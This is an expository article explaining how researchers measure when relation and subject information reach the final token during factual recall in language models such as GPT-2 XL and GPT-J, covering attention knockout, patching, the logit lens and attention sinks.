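# When relation and subject information reach the final token in language models

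## How a language model completes a factual sentence, and how timing is measured

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes, for every entry in a fixed vocabulary, the probability that this entry comes next. After "The capital of France is", a good model puts most of the probability on "Paris". The prompt doesn't contain the answer, so it must come from the model's trained weights, and researchers call this factual recall. The subject of such a prompt is the thing the sentence is about, here France (some papers call it the entity). The relation is the property in question, "capital of". The attribute is the correct answer, Paris (some papers call it the object). The final token is the last piece of the prompt, here "is", and the model predicts the next word at that position.

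The model needs both "France" and "capital of" to determine the answer, since "France" is also associated with "French" and "Europe". It has to combine the two by the time it finishes processing "is". *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) reported that in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, relation information reaches the final token before subject information. How general that order is depends a good deal on what "before" means.

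Geva and colleagues use the example "Beats Music is owned by", with the attribute "Apple". Unlike in the France prompt, the subject comes first, and the final token, "by", is itself a relation word, so the final position contains part of the relation before the model does any computation. Geva and colleagues count every non-subject token as relation, except the last position, which they treat separately. By that rule, even the "The" in "The capital of France is" counts as relation. *Paths Not Taken* (2025), a study of recall in many languages, instead lists the words that express the relation and blocks only those.

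### Tokens, layers and hidden states

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). A subject therefore often spans several tokens, and much of the research concerns the last of them. The model's next token may also be only a fragment of the attribute. If it is "Wash", Geva and colleagues count that as the answer "Washington".

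Each token becomes a vector, and a stack of layers then modifies that vector step by step. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers and GPT-J has 28. The vector for token $i$ after layer $\ell$ is its hidden state, $\mathbf{x}_i^{\ell}$, and every layer updates it by addition:

$$\mathbf{x}_i^{\ell} = \underbrace{\mathbf{x}_i^{\ell-1}}_{\text{previous state}} + \underbrace{\mathbf{a}_i^{\ell}}_{\text{attention output}} + \underbrace{\mathbf{m}_i^{\ell}}_{\text{MLP output}}$$

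Here $\mathbf{a}_i^{\ell}$ is the output of the layer's attention part and $\mathbf{m}_i^{\ell}$ is the output of its MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network that processes each token's vector separately. After the last layer, an output layer turns the vector into one score per vocabulary entry, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The model does this at every position, but only the result at the final token matters for recall.

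Attention is the part that mixes positions. Each layer has $H$ attention heads working in parallel, and each head computes its own table of weights, $A$:

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d/H}} + M\right), \qquad Q = XW_Q, \quad K = XW_K$$

$X$ holds the hidden states from the layer below, one row of length $d$ per token. The learned matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$ turn each hidden state into a query and a key, and the product compares every query with every key. The softmax runs along each row, so the entry in row $r$ and column $c$ is the weight of position $c$ in the head's output at position $r$. The head transforms the hidden states with two more learned matrices and adds them up using these weights. The sum over heads is $\mathbf{a}_r^{\ell}$.

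The mask matrix $M$ is zero where $c \le r$ and $-\infty$ where $c > r$. The softmax turns $-\infty$ into a weight of exactly zero, so no token can use information from tokens to its right.

Since the MLP works on each token separately, attention is the only route between positions. The vector for "is" starts with no information about France, so any that it holds twenty layers later came through attention, possibly by way of another token. Word order determines which indirect routes are possible. In "The capital of France is", the words "capital of" come before "France", so relation information can pass into the state at "France" and from there to "is". Subject information has no indirect route in this sentence if "France" is a single token. In "Beats Music is owned by", the subject comes first, so the state at "Music" cannot receive relation information, but "owned" can pick up information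 about Beats Music and pass it to "by". *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) found evidence of this kind of indirect route in prompts like "Fact: Mike Trout plays the sport of". Blocking attention from the earlier relation words to the subject changed what the model drew from the relation words, which indicates that some information about the player normally moves into those words first.

### The three-step account

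In Geva and colleagues' account of recall, MLPs in the early layers add facts about the subject to the hidden state at its last token, so the state at "Music" comes to contain many things associated with the company. Meanwhile, the relation reaches the final token. In the upper layers, attention heads at the final token use the relation to select the matching attribute from the subject's state and copy it to the final token, a step called attribute extraction.

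The evidence for the enrichment step comes from a score they call the attributes rate. They applied the model's output layer to the hidden state at the last subject token, took the 50 highest-scoring vocabulary entries, and counted how many occur in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words and fragments. The rate climbs through the layers to nearly 50%. In GPT-2 XL, it is 4.1% for the average of the subject's raw token vectors, before any layer has run. For the hockey player Mark Messier, the top entries in that model change from "Jr", "Sr" and "era" at layer 25 to "Hockey", "NHL" and "Rangers" at layer 35. To find out which part of the network produces the enrichment, they zeroed the MLP or attention updates at the last subject token across ten consecutive layers. Removing the early MLP updates lowered the rate by about 88%, compared with less than 30% for the attention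 updates. They also split MLP updates into components and found one at layer 20 that promotes "Technologies", "Apple" and "iPod" for "Beats Music". The mask prevents the subject tokens from attending to "owned by" in that prompt, so the question has no influence on the promotion of "Apple".

Which component does the enriching seems to depend on the model. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, compared 17 models and found that early MLPs contributed more in the GPT and Llama families, while early attention contributed more in Qwen models and a DeepSeek model built on Qwen. Restoring early attention outputs in a damaged run helped the Qwen-based models a lot, but cutting the same outputs hardly hurt them. Choe and colleagues attributed this mismatch to a cutting method that did not suppress attention enough. When they set the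 updates to zero instead, the results also pointed to attention. Their explanation is reasonable, but they proposed it after seeing the mismatch.

### Depth as time, and four ways to measure it

"Time" in this literature means depth. The model computes its layers in order, so "early" means a low layer number and "late" a high one. The order of words in the sentence does not determine this timing. "Capital of" comes before "France", but information from either one could reach "is" at an earlier layer. Layer numbers are not comparable between models either, since layer 20 is before the middle of GPT-2 XL but more than two thirds of the way through GPT-J.

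Attention knockout blocks attention from one position to another. To stop the final token, at position $N$, from attending to position $c$, the experimenter sets $M_{Nc} = -\infty$ in every head of the chosen layers, just as the model already does for later tokens, and measures how far the probability of the answer falls. A large fall means that the prediction depended on that attention in those layers. A small fall is harder to interpret, because the information may have crossed in an unblocked layer. Geva and colleagues, who proposed the method, call this leakage, and to limit it they block a window of consecutive layers at once.

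Activation patching replaces hidden states without blocking the paths that information takes through the model. The experimenter runs one prompt, saves a hidden state, and puts it in place of the corresponding state while the model runs a second prompt. What this tests depends on how the two prompts differ. For example, *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains that swapping between a prompt that asks for the Colosseum's city and one that asks for its country finds the states that determine which attribute the model recalls, while swapping the Colosseum for the Louvre finds those that deal with the landmark. Heimersheim and Nanda also stress that the direction of the swap matters. Putting a state from a good run into a corrupted one tests whether that state is sufficient to restore the answer, while putting a corrupted state into a good run tests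 whether the original was necessary. The two tests can give different results. If an answer needs two pieces of information and the corrupted run lacks both, restoring either one alone won't restore the answer, and an experimenter might wrongly conclude that neither matters.

Causal tracing is a variant of patching that needs only one prompt. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, ran the prompt normally, ran it again with random noise added to the subject's token vectors, and then repeated the noisy run while restoring a single clean hidden state $h_i^{\ell}$ at one token and one layer. With $o$ as the attribute and an asterisk for the noisy run, the indirect effect of that state is

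$$\mathrm{IE} = \mathbb{P}_{*,\,\mathrm{clean}\ h_i^{\ell}}[o] - \mathbb{P}_{*}[o]$$

that is, how much probability the answer regains. Over 1,000 statements in GPT-2 XL, noise cost the answer 18.6 percentage points on average, and restoring the state at the last subject token at layer 15 won back 8.7 of them. The other place where restoration helped was the final token in the last layers, which is what anyone would expect, given that the prediction is about to come out there. Note that the noise hits only the subject. In this form the method follows subject information and has little to offer on when the relation arrives. It is also touchy: Heimersheim and Nanda report that with slightly less noise than Meng and colleagues used, the model can recover the right answer unaided. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found more generally that the choice of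 corruption and of metric can change what a patching experiment appears to show.

The logit lens applies the model's output layer to a hidden state from the middle of the network, as if the model stopped there, and gives a ranking of words. It doesn't change the run. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced it in the post *interpreting GPT*, where GPT-2's early guesses were often nonsense, then words of roughly the right type, then good candidates. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", the model's guess was "oreceptor" before it became "oregressive". The lens works because layers add to the vector, which tends to keep it in one format. If a network rotated its vectors at every layer, it could do the same computation, but the lens would show gibberish. Geva and colleagues therefore treat the lens as an approximation, and a poorer one in early layers. They also applied it to the attention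 update $\mathbf{a}_N^{\ell}$ alone. They call it an extraction event when the top word of that update is the model's eventual answer. In GPT-2 XL, 68.2% of the prompts had an extraction event in at least one layer.

### What "arrives first" can mean

One possible claim is that "is" has to attend to "capital of" in lower layers than to "France". Knockout tests this claim, which is about information moving between positions and doesn't specify what that information is.

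A different claim is that one can decode the relation from the hidden state at "is" in a lower layer than the subject or the answer. The logit lens is better suited to detecting the answer than the relation, because it ranks candidates for the next word. It can detect "Paris", but a state that carried "capital of" and nothing about France would at best produce a mix of capitals. Studies of this kind often report the lowest layer at which the eventual answer passes some rank. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) does this with the tuned lens, a version of the logit lens with a learned correction for each layer.

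The claim may instead be that, from some layer on, the state at "is" controls the answer. Patching tests this by replacing that state with one from a prompt about France's language and checking whether the model answers "French".

The layers where information can be decoded from a token can differ widely from those where changing the token affects the model's answer. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a 12-layer image model to count objects and studied its summary token, whose role is roughly that of the final token in a language model. By the middle layers, a simple classifier could decode the count from that token with over 90% accuracy, but swapping the token between images changed the model's answer only in the final layers. Swapping the tokens at the objects themselves changed the answer in the middle layers, even though a classifier could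 recover little of the count from them. This result from one small vision model doesn't establish how a language model links France to Paris, but it does show that the two measurements are not interchangeable. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) likewise warn against drawing hasty conclusions from the mere presence of information in a network.

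There is also a reason to expect information to start reaching the final token before the state there determines the answer. Suppose an experimenter takes the state at the final token of "The capital of Japan is" and puts it into the same position in "The capital of France is" at a middle layer. Later layers can still attend to the unchanged "France" token and retrieve "Paris", so the swap changes the answer only if it comes after most of that retrieval. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* reports a result consistent with this, from moving the state at the answering position of a sentiment-labelling prompt into a multiple-choice exam prompt. The model still chose among the exam's options after a swap in the early layers, but gave one of the sentiment labels after a swap in the late layers.

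So the layer where a knockout does the most damage can differ from the layer where a patch starts to succeed, even in the same model on the same prompt. The order Geva and colleagues reported for GPT-2 XL and GPT-J describes which words the final token had to attend to, and in which layers. In *Relation Before Entity*, Agarwal (2026) swapped final-token states between prompts in Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Phi-2 models and found that the relation also starts to control the output before the subject does.

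## GPT-2 XL and GPT-J: blocking the final token's attention

Geva and colleagues took their prompts from CounterFact, a dataset of factual statements compiled by Meng and colleagues. To restrict the analysis to predictions in which the model retrieves an attribute, they kept only prompts that the model under study completes correctly, which left 1,209 for GPT-2 XL and 1,199 for GPT-J. The filter is imperfect because a model can also guess correctly, and this affects the results.

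GPT-2 XL has 1.5 billion parameters and GPT-J has 6 billion. They also arrange their layers differently. In GPT-2 XL, each layer's MLP works on the hidden state after that layer's attention has updated it. In GPT-J, the attention and the MLP both work on the previous layer's hidden state, in parallel. A result that holds in both models is therefore not specific to either arrangement.

### What the block does inside a head

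Geva and colleagues divided each prompt into the subject tokens, the non-subject tokens before the last one (these count as the relation), and the final token itself. For each group in turn, they blocked the final token's attention to that group within a window of layers. If $B$ is the set of blocked positions and $W$ is the set of layers in the window, the change to the mask is

$$M_{Nc}^{\ell,j} = -\infty \qquad \text{for all } c \in B,\quad \ell \in W,\quad j \in [1,H]$$

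where $N$ is the final position and $j$ runs over the attention heads. All other attention stays as it was, including attention among the earlier tokens. The window was 9 layers wide in GPT-2 XL and 5 in GPT-J, a little under a fifth of the network in either case. They placed the window around each layer in turn and recorded the relative change in the answer's probability, $(p_{\text{blocked}} - p)/p$. A drop of 60% would take an answer from a probability of 0.50 to 0.20, and it might still be the model's first choice.

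The blocked positions now have zero weight, and since the weights in a row still have to sum to one, the others grow. If $A_{Nc}$ is the weight a head would normally give to position $c$, its weight after the block is

$$A'_{Nc} = \frac{A_{Nc}}{1 - \sum_{b \in B} A_{Nb}} \qquad \text{for } c \notin B$$

The example below shows this for one head at the final token of "The capital of France is", with invented starting weights.

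| Position | Normal weight | Subject blocked | Relation blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The" (first token) | 0.50 | 0.625 | 0 |
| "capital of" | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0 |
| "France" | 0.20 | 0 | 0.667 |
| "is" (final token) | 0.10 | 0.125 | 0.333 |

Blocking "France" removes 0.20 of the weight, and dividing the other weights by the remaining 0.80 gives 0.625, 0.25 and 0.125. The head's output therefore loses the contribution from "France", and every other contribution grows by 25%. A head that normally puts 0.90 of its weight on "France" would amplify the rest tenfold, and such heads presumably matter most for extraction. Some of the damage in a knockout experiment may therefore come from an unusual mixture of inputs, in addition to the missing subject.

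Because "The" counts as part of the relation, blocking the relation removes 0.70 of the head's attention weight, even though "capital of" had only 0.20. Geva and colleagues therefore checked the first token separately.

### Two drops at different depths

Blocking the final token's attention to the subject tokens reduced the answer's probability most in the middle-upper layers, by up to 60%. Blocking its attention to the non-subject tokens reduced the probability by 35% to 45%, with the largest drop in earlier layers. The order was the same in both models and did not change in checks on word order, the first token and the width of the window. Geva and colleagues describe the two peaks as separate stages of the computation, in which critical information reaches the final token first from the relation and then from the subject.

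They also tested which subject token the final token depends on. Because of the mask, only the last token of a subject can attend to all the others, so a complete representation of "Beats Music" can form at "Music" but not at "Beats". In GPT-2 XL, they blocked the final token's attention to all but one of the subject tokens. The prediction typically lost between 50% and 100% of its probability when the last subject token was among those blocked, and was usually preserved when that token was left open. This fits well with the enrichment step in their account, which takes place at the last subject token.

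The subject peak marks the layers where the model can't do without the subject tokens, but the first subject information may well reach the final token earlier. Each block covers only a few layers and leaves the rest open. Suppose the final token normally picks up something about France at layer 10 and again at layer 30. Blocking layers 6 to 14 might not hurt the prediction, because the final token can still get the information at layer 30.

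The early relation drop needs explaining because, in "Beats Music is owned by", heads in the upper layers can still attend to "owned". Either no upper-layer heads pick up the relation from that word, or the relation must reach the final token before those layers. Geva and colleagues' interpretation is closer to the second. They regard the final token's state, once it contains the relation, as a query that the upper layers apply to the subject, so the relation must arrive before the lookup. The knockout results are compatible with this but don't establish it, because blocking attention shows only that the prediction depended on something from those positions.

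### When the answer appears in the attention output

To find out what information passes from the subject to the final token, Geva and colleagues counted extraction events, in which the top word of the final token's attention update, $\arg\max(E\,\mathbf{a}_N^{\ell})$ with $E$ as the output matrix, is the model's eventual answer. This criterion is strict because the answer must rank above some 50,000 other vocabulary entries using the update alone, without the rest of the hidden state. Even so, 76.7% of the GPT-J prompts and 68.2% of the GPT-2 XL prompts had an extraction event in at least one layer, with about two such layers per prompt on average. These layers fall in the same range as those where blocking attention to the subject harms predictions most, which is the main reason to think that the information passing there is the answer itself.

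When Geva and colleagues applied the lens to the subject's state at extraction events, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average, and a single attention update moved it to first place. Attention therefore does more than copy the top-ranked word from the subject. MLP updates at the final token also produced extraction events, but in fewer prompts (31.3% in GPT-2 XL and 41% in GPT-J).

They then blocked parts of the final token's attention and repeated the count. The figures are the percentages of prompts that still had at least one extraction event in an attention update.

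| What the final token can't attend to | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing blocked | 68.2 | 76.7 |
| Subject tokens | 30.2 | 27.8 |
| Last subject token only | 37.7 | 41.1 |
| Non-subject tokens, including itself | 31.5 | 45.6 |
| Non-subject tokens, except itself | 42.1 | 44.4 |
| Itself only | 39.4 | 46.7 |
| Everything except the last subject token and itself | 44.4 | 34.8 |
| Everything except itself | 32.9 | 24.8 |
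| Everything except the first token | 0 | 0 |

In GPT-2 XL, blocking the final token's attention to the subject more than halves the rate, to 30.2%, and blocking its attention to the non-subject tokens lowers the rate to 31.5%. The second test also blocks the final token's attention to itself. Without that block, the rate is 42.1%. The difference is larger in GPT-J, where blocking the subject lowers the rate by 49 percentage points and blocking the non-subject tokens lowers it by 31.

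Geva and colleagues highlight the 44.4% result for GPT-2 XL when the final token can attend only to itself and the last subject token. This is higher than when either the subject or the non-subject tokens are blocked, so they conclude that the critical information is at those two positions. That conclusion is reasonable for GPT-2 XL, but the same condition gives 34.8% for GPT-J, well below the 45.6% that remains after blocking all non-subject tokens. The larger model therefore seems to draw on more than those two positions.

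Blocking only the final token's attention to itself takes GPT-2 XL from 68.2% to 39.4%, nearly as large a drop as blocking the last subject token causes. The state at "by" may be that important as an input to attention, or almost any block may upset the weights enough to push the answer out of first place. The experiment has no control that would help distinguish these explanations, such as blocking a single word that ought not to matter. The fall from 68.2% to 30.2% therefore probably overstates how much of the extraction depends specifically on the subject.

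Geva and colleagues also looked for evidence in the attention parameters. They multiplied each head's learned matrices by the vocabulary embeddings on both sides, which gives a rough table of what the head would output for each input token. In 30.2% of the extraction events in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% of those in GPT-J, a head had the correct answer among its top ten outputs for one of the subject's tokens. For example, a head in layer 37 of GPT-2 XL links "iPod" to "Apple". These links were spread over 150 heads, mostly between layers 24 and 45, again in the upper part of the network. The method is an approximation, because a head in layer 37 receives processed hidden states, not raw token vectors.

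### Feeding early states to later layers

Blocking attention indicates when the final token needs to attend to each group of words, but not whether the states at those words are usable earlier. To test this, Geva and colleagues took the states at the subject tokens after layer 0 (the raw token vectors), 1, 5, 10 or 20, and supplied them to the attention part of every later layer in place of the current ones. For example, a head in layer 35 would attend to "Music" as it stood after layer 5, with most of the enrichment missing. The researchers did the same for the final token and for the other non-subject tokens, and counted extraction events each time.

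Early subject states reduced the extraction rate by up to 50%. Early non-subject states reduced it less, except for raw token vectors, which lowered the rate in GPT-2 XL from 0.68 in an undisturbed run to 0.05. With non-subject states from after the first layer, the rate was 0.59. So one layer of processing makes a non-subject token like "owned" nearly as useful to the final token as later layers do, while a subject token like "Music" keeps improving for much longer. Geva and colleagues conclude that the non-subject states are ready very early in the computation.

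This plausibly explains why relation information reaches the final token before subject information. The model can use the relation words almost at once, but the subject becomes usable only later. Early availability doesn't guarantee that the final token attends to the relation words early, but the knockout experiment shows that it does. The two results support each other because they could easily have disagreed.

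The freezing test also bears on how to interpret the knockout results. "Owned" can pass on information about Beats Music, so the damage from blocking it might partly come from losing subject information. But a state frozen after layer 1 has had only one chance to attend to the subject, before nearly all of the enrichment. If most extraction survives with the relation words frozen this early, then most prompts don't seem to need enriched subject information to travel through those words. Given the difference between 0.59 and 0.68, some prompts may still depend on that route, though not many.

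Geva and colleagues also ran a check without blocking or replacing anything. For each layer and position, they multiplied the hidden state by the gradient of the predicted word's score with respect to that state, which estimates how much the state contributes to the score. Averaged over the prompts, the subject tokens remained relevant until about two thirds of the way through the network, while the relation words, such as "owned" in the Beats Music prompt, mattered in the first few layers and then faded. A gradient reflects every route from a state to the output, including routes through other tokens, so this method avoids the main limitation of knockout. However, a gradient describes the effect of very small changes, so it may be a poor guide to the effect of removing the state entirely.

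### Recall, guesswork and cues in the prompt

Keeping only the prompts that a model answers correctly does not ensure that it recalled the facts. If a model completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden", it may know where the author was born, or the name may simply look Swedish. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2025), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, looked for such cases among the 1,209 CounterFact prompts for GPT-2 XL. They replaced the subject with a word such as "It" or "He" and checked whether the model's answer was still among its top ten predictions. They also asked the model in which city or country a given name is common. These tests suggest that the model may have relied on such cues for 510 of the prompts, including 335 where the cue was in the wording of the question alone. One example is "MacApp, a product created by", where "Apple" is a good guess for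 almost any product. Another 8 prompts contain the word "not", so the answer counted as correct is false.

The figure of 510 could be too high or too low. A cue in the prompt doesn't prove that the model used it, since GPT-2 XL might also know who made MacApp, and Saynova and colleagues found cues that their tests had missed. They estimate that about 478 of the prompts, only 40% of the sample, are likely to involve exact recall, because the subject is popular enough on Wikipedia for the model to have memorised the fact and the tests found no cue. Some of the extraction heads that Geva and colleagues describe also seem to produce educated guesses. One in layer 31 links "Sven" to "Swedish" and "oglu" to "Turkish", which would produce a nationality for a person the model had never encountered.

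Saynova and colleagues then built a set of prompts for each of four situations and ran the same knockout on GPT-2 XL, again with a window of 9 layers. For exact recall, they required a popular subject, a correct answer among the model's top three predictions for at least five paraphrases, and no cue that their tests could detect. In the guesswork set, the model's answer is of the right type but isn't consistent across paraphrases, and it can be wrong. The cue-based set uses invented people and places, so the model can't have memorised anything about them. The last set consists of ordinary Wikipedia sentences whose next word isn't a fact.

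| Type of prediction | Drop from blocking the subject | Drop from blocking non-subject tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Exact recall | 80% | 15% to 45% |
| Guesswork | 40% | 50% |
| Cue-based answer | None | 20% |
| Ordinary text | 7% | 50% |

The original 60% for the subject lies halfway between the figures for exact recall and guesswork, and Saynova and colleagues suggest that Geva and colleagues had in effect averaged over the two. They consider the finding about the subject confirmed, and even stronger for exact recall. They consider the finding about the relation less well supported, because early non-subject information matters less when the model knows the fact than when it is guessing.

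In the exact recall set, the effect of blocking the subject stays in the middle-upper layers, even though blocking the relation words has a smaller effect. In the guesswork set, blocking the subject does more damage in early layers than in late ones, so it is much less clear that relation information arrives first and subject information later. All of these prompts begin with the subject, so blocking the subject also blocks the first token, which may account for some of the early damage. Cue-based answers show almost no order, because the model can produce them without the final token attending to the subject at all. That is a little surprising when the cue is in the name itself. Information about the name may already have moved into later words, or the average may mostly reflect prompts where the wording of the question gives the answer away.

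The order in the original experiment is therefore an average over prompts that the model probably handles in different ways. It describes exact recall best, although the 1,322 recall prompts for GPT-2 XL express only 191 different facts. Saynova and colleagues also report that their results change with how probable the model's prediction was initially.

### Routes around the block

Blocking attention in layers 20 to 28 of GPT-2 XL leaves the other 39 layers open. Whatever the final token took from "France" in layers 1 to 19 stays in its hidden state, because each layer adds to the state without erasing it. Geva and colleagues blocked several layers at once to limit this leakage. If the model can attend to the same word in neighbouring layers, blocking only one layer may have no visible effect even though the information is essential. A wider window closes more of these alternatives but shows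 less precisely which layer mattered.

The extraction table suggests that leakage is substantial. When the final token could attend only to itself, it still produced an extraction event in 32.9% of the GPT-2 XL prompts. In a few prompts, the last word reveals the answer, as in one about a professional who plays "the sport of ice". In the rest, the final token could have contained information about the subject only if that information had already reached it in layers outside the block.

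Widening the window does not block routes through other tokens. In "The capital of France is", the relation can still reach the final token through "France" when the final token's attention to "capital of" is blocked, whatever the window size.

Recent work on vision-language models, which take an image as well as text, observed such a route in use. In *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026) showed a model a strip of panels and asked which letter was inside a named shape, such as a star. The model computed the location of the correct panel at the word "star", and other attention heads then carried that location to the final token. To find out which tokens these heads took it from, Gandikota and colleagues replaced what the heads read with values from a run on a different image and question, and counted how often the answer switched to the letter at the other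 run's location. The answer switched in 47.3% of cases when they replaced only the values at the shape's name, in 9.9% when they replaced only those at the question mark after it, and in 87.5% when they replaced those at all the earlier tokens. The question mark seems to have received some of the location too, so blocking attention to "star" alone would still let the final token read part of it.

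If blocking the final token's attention does little damage, the model may normally send the information by another route, or it may switch to another route only when the first is blocked. Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026) found evidence of such switching in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*. When a model had to name an object in a picture, they replaced the states at all the text tokens with states from a run on a different picture. The answer still followed the original image in 100% of synthetic cases and 96.7% of natural-image cases, so the model evidently did not normally use the text tokens to carry this information. Yet when they blocked the final token's attention to the image, the model rerouted the information through the text tokens and performed about as well as before.

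These are different models on visual tasks, and Salazar and colleagues note that backup mechanisms in text-only language models usually compensate only in part. The 60% drop in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J is evidence that those models had no adequate substitute for attending to the subject. Geva and colleagues defend their method on similar grounds. They were looking for links that the prediction needs, and if blocking a link badly damages the prediction, that link is critical even if some information still gets through by another route.

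That defence works for the peaks, but the claim about order also relies on the layers where blocking did less damage, and the defence doesn't apply to those. Subject information might reach the final token gradually throughout the lower layers without blocking any single window of layers having a noticeable effect. The early relation peak and the later subject peak are good evidence about when GPT-2 XL and GPT-J depend on each group of words, but they don't establish the earliest layer at which subject information reaches the final token.

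## Word order, the first token and block width in the GPT results

The knockout curves for GPT-2 XL and GPT-J average over prompts with different word orders, include the first token without special treatment, and depend on how many layers the experimenter blocks at once. Any of these choices could create or shift an early relation peak. Geva and colleagues checked all three in an appendix, and the relation result changed much more than the subject result.

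### Subject first or relation first

They divided the prompts into those that open with the subject, such as "Edvard Grieg, playing the", and those that mention it later, such as "The mother tongue of Pietro Mennea is", and repeated the block on each set. Blocking the subject hurts predictions in the same range of layers in both sets. In the Mennea prompt, the subject's last token can attend to "mother tongue", so the model could in principle compute "Italian" there before the final token needs it. If it does, the answer doesn't seem to reach the final token any earlier than in subject-first prompts.

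The relation curve depends on word order. When relation words come before the subject, blocking them hurts the prediction more, and the effect spreads over all the layers. Taken at face value, this would mean that the final token draws on the relation words in every layer, which fits poorly with a relation stage followed by a subject stage.

Geva and colleagues suggest another explanation, the first-position bias. In GPT-like models, blocking attention to the first token usually greatly lowers the probability of the answer, whatever that token is. In the Mennea prompt the first token is "The", which counts as relation, while in the Grieg prompt it belongs to the subject. The bias therefore inflates the relation curve in one set of prompts and the subject curve in the other.

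The relation curve for subject-first prompts is therefore free of the bias, and it still shows the early relation drop. In those prompts, however, blocking "playing" may also remove information about Grieg that has reached that word. Relation words before the subject don't have that problem, but they include the first token, so neither set of prompts cleanly measures the relation by itself.

### Leaving the first token open

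Geva and colleagues then repeated the original experiment on all the prompts, but always let the final token attend to the first token. In both models, the relation and subject effects still peaked at different depths, but they were smaller. Blocking the subject now lowered the answer's probability by up to 40%, compared with 60% before. In GPT-J, blocking the relation words in layers 5 to 20 had consistently lowered it by about 20%, and now lowered it by less than 5%. More than three quarters of the relation effect in those layers therefore depended on blocking the first token.

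The 40% for the subject may be too low. If a prompt begins with "Beats Music", leaving the first token open also leaves "Beats" open, which is part of the subject. If the subject is a single token at the start of the prompt, none of it is blocked. Prompts with a later subject are unaffected, so the whole reduction must come from prompts that begin with the subject. In those prompts, the reduction comes partly from removing the bias and partly from letting real subject information through.

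The invented attention head from the France example shows how the first token can distort the relation result. These are its weights at "is" under three different blocks:

| Position | Normal weight | Only "The" blocked | Only "capital of" blocked | Both blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The" (first token) | 0.50 | 0 | 0.625 | 0 |
| "capital of" | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| "France" | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.667 |
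| "is" (final token) | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.125 | 0.333 |

Blocking "capital of" alone raises the weight of "France" only from 0.20 to 0.25. Blocking both "The" and "capital of" removes 0.70 of the head's attention and raises "France" to 0.67. In an early layer, "France" hasn't yet gone through most of its enrichment, so the final token would take in a large amount of partly processed subject information, along with more of its own state. The probability of "Paris" might fall for that reason, and the experimenter would record an early relation effect even if blocking "capital of" had removed no information needed for the prediction.

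### Why the first token matters so much

The weight of 0.50 on "The" is invented but plausible. A token that attracts a lot of attention regardless of its meaning is called an attention sink. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, measured the effect in GPT-2 XL itself. On natural text, 77% of its heads gave the first token an average weight above 0.3. On random sequences of tokens, 70% did, so the effect depends little on whether the text is meaningful.

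Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, traced the cause of the attention sink in the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. Like the larger GPT-2 models, it adds a learned vector for each position to the token's own vector. Across layers 4 to 11, the first position received 56% of the attention from tokens in the second half of the input. Setting the first token's own vector to zero left that figure unchanged, but replacing its position vector with that of the second token cut the figure to under 2%. That explains why it doesn't matter which word comes first. The circuit may differ in GPT-2 XL, and it must differ in GPT-J, which has no learned position vectors. Ran-Milo and colleagues argue that sinks arise from different components in different architectures. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need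 LayerNorm at Inference Time*, noted that hidden states at the first position have consistently higher variance across the GPT-2 family, including XL, which is at least a sign of something similar in the larger models.

What a head gets from the sink is mostly a way to do very little. The vector that a head copies from a position is called its value, and the first token's value is often close to zero. Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, show that the head's output at the final token is then approximately

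$$\mathbf{o}_N \approx (1 - A_{N1}) \sum_{c \neq 1} \tilde{A}_{Nc}\,\mathbf{v}_c$$

where $A_{N1}$ is the weight on the first token, $\mathbf{v}_c$ is the value at position $c$, and $\tilde{A}_{Nc}$ are the other weights, rescaled to sum to one. The factor $1 - A_{N1}$ works like a volume control. For the head in the table it is 0.5, and blocking "The" sets it to 1, which doubles the output. A head that normally puts 0.95 of its weight on the first token would become twenty times as loud.

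Experiments by Fu and colleagues on Qwen3-8B suggest that this picture fits some heads much better than others. Setting the first token's value to zero in heads with an average sink weight above 0.75 left the model's mean score on nine benchmarks unchanged, at 70.4. Doing so in every head lowered the mean to 64.1 and the score on the knowledge test MMLU from 75.4 to 50.3. They call the loss across all heads negligible, which is hard to reconcile with the drop in MMLU. The first token evidently supplies something useful to the heads that attend to it less.

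Unlike knockout, setting a token's value to zero leaves the attention weights on other tokens unchanged. Zeroing the value of "The" leaves "France" at a weight of 0.20, while blocking attention to "The" raises it to 0.40. Geva and colleagues describe zeroing values as having effectively the same blocking effect as their method. The difference is minor for a token with a small weight, but for a sink it may account for most of the damage. Their extraction counts also support this, because extraction events disappeared in both models when the final token could attend only to the first token, so the answer doesn't come from the first token.

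Researchers disagree about why models develop sinks. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) argues that sinks stop deep models from mixing their tokens together too much. In Gemma 7B, changing one word, such as "greatest" to "best", disturbed the other tokens' states far more when the input lacked the special start token that normally serves as the sink. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) reports that design choices can suppress sinks without making the model worse at predicting text, so sinks may not be necessary. This dispute hardly matters for a knockout experiment, because GPT-2 XL and GPT-J already depend on their first token, and abruptly cutting it off can do damage even if another model could manage without it.

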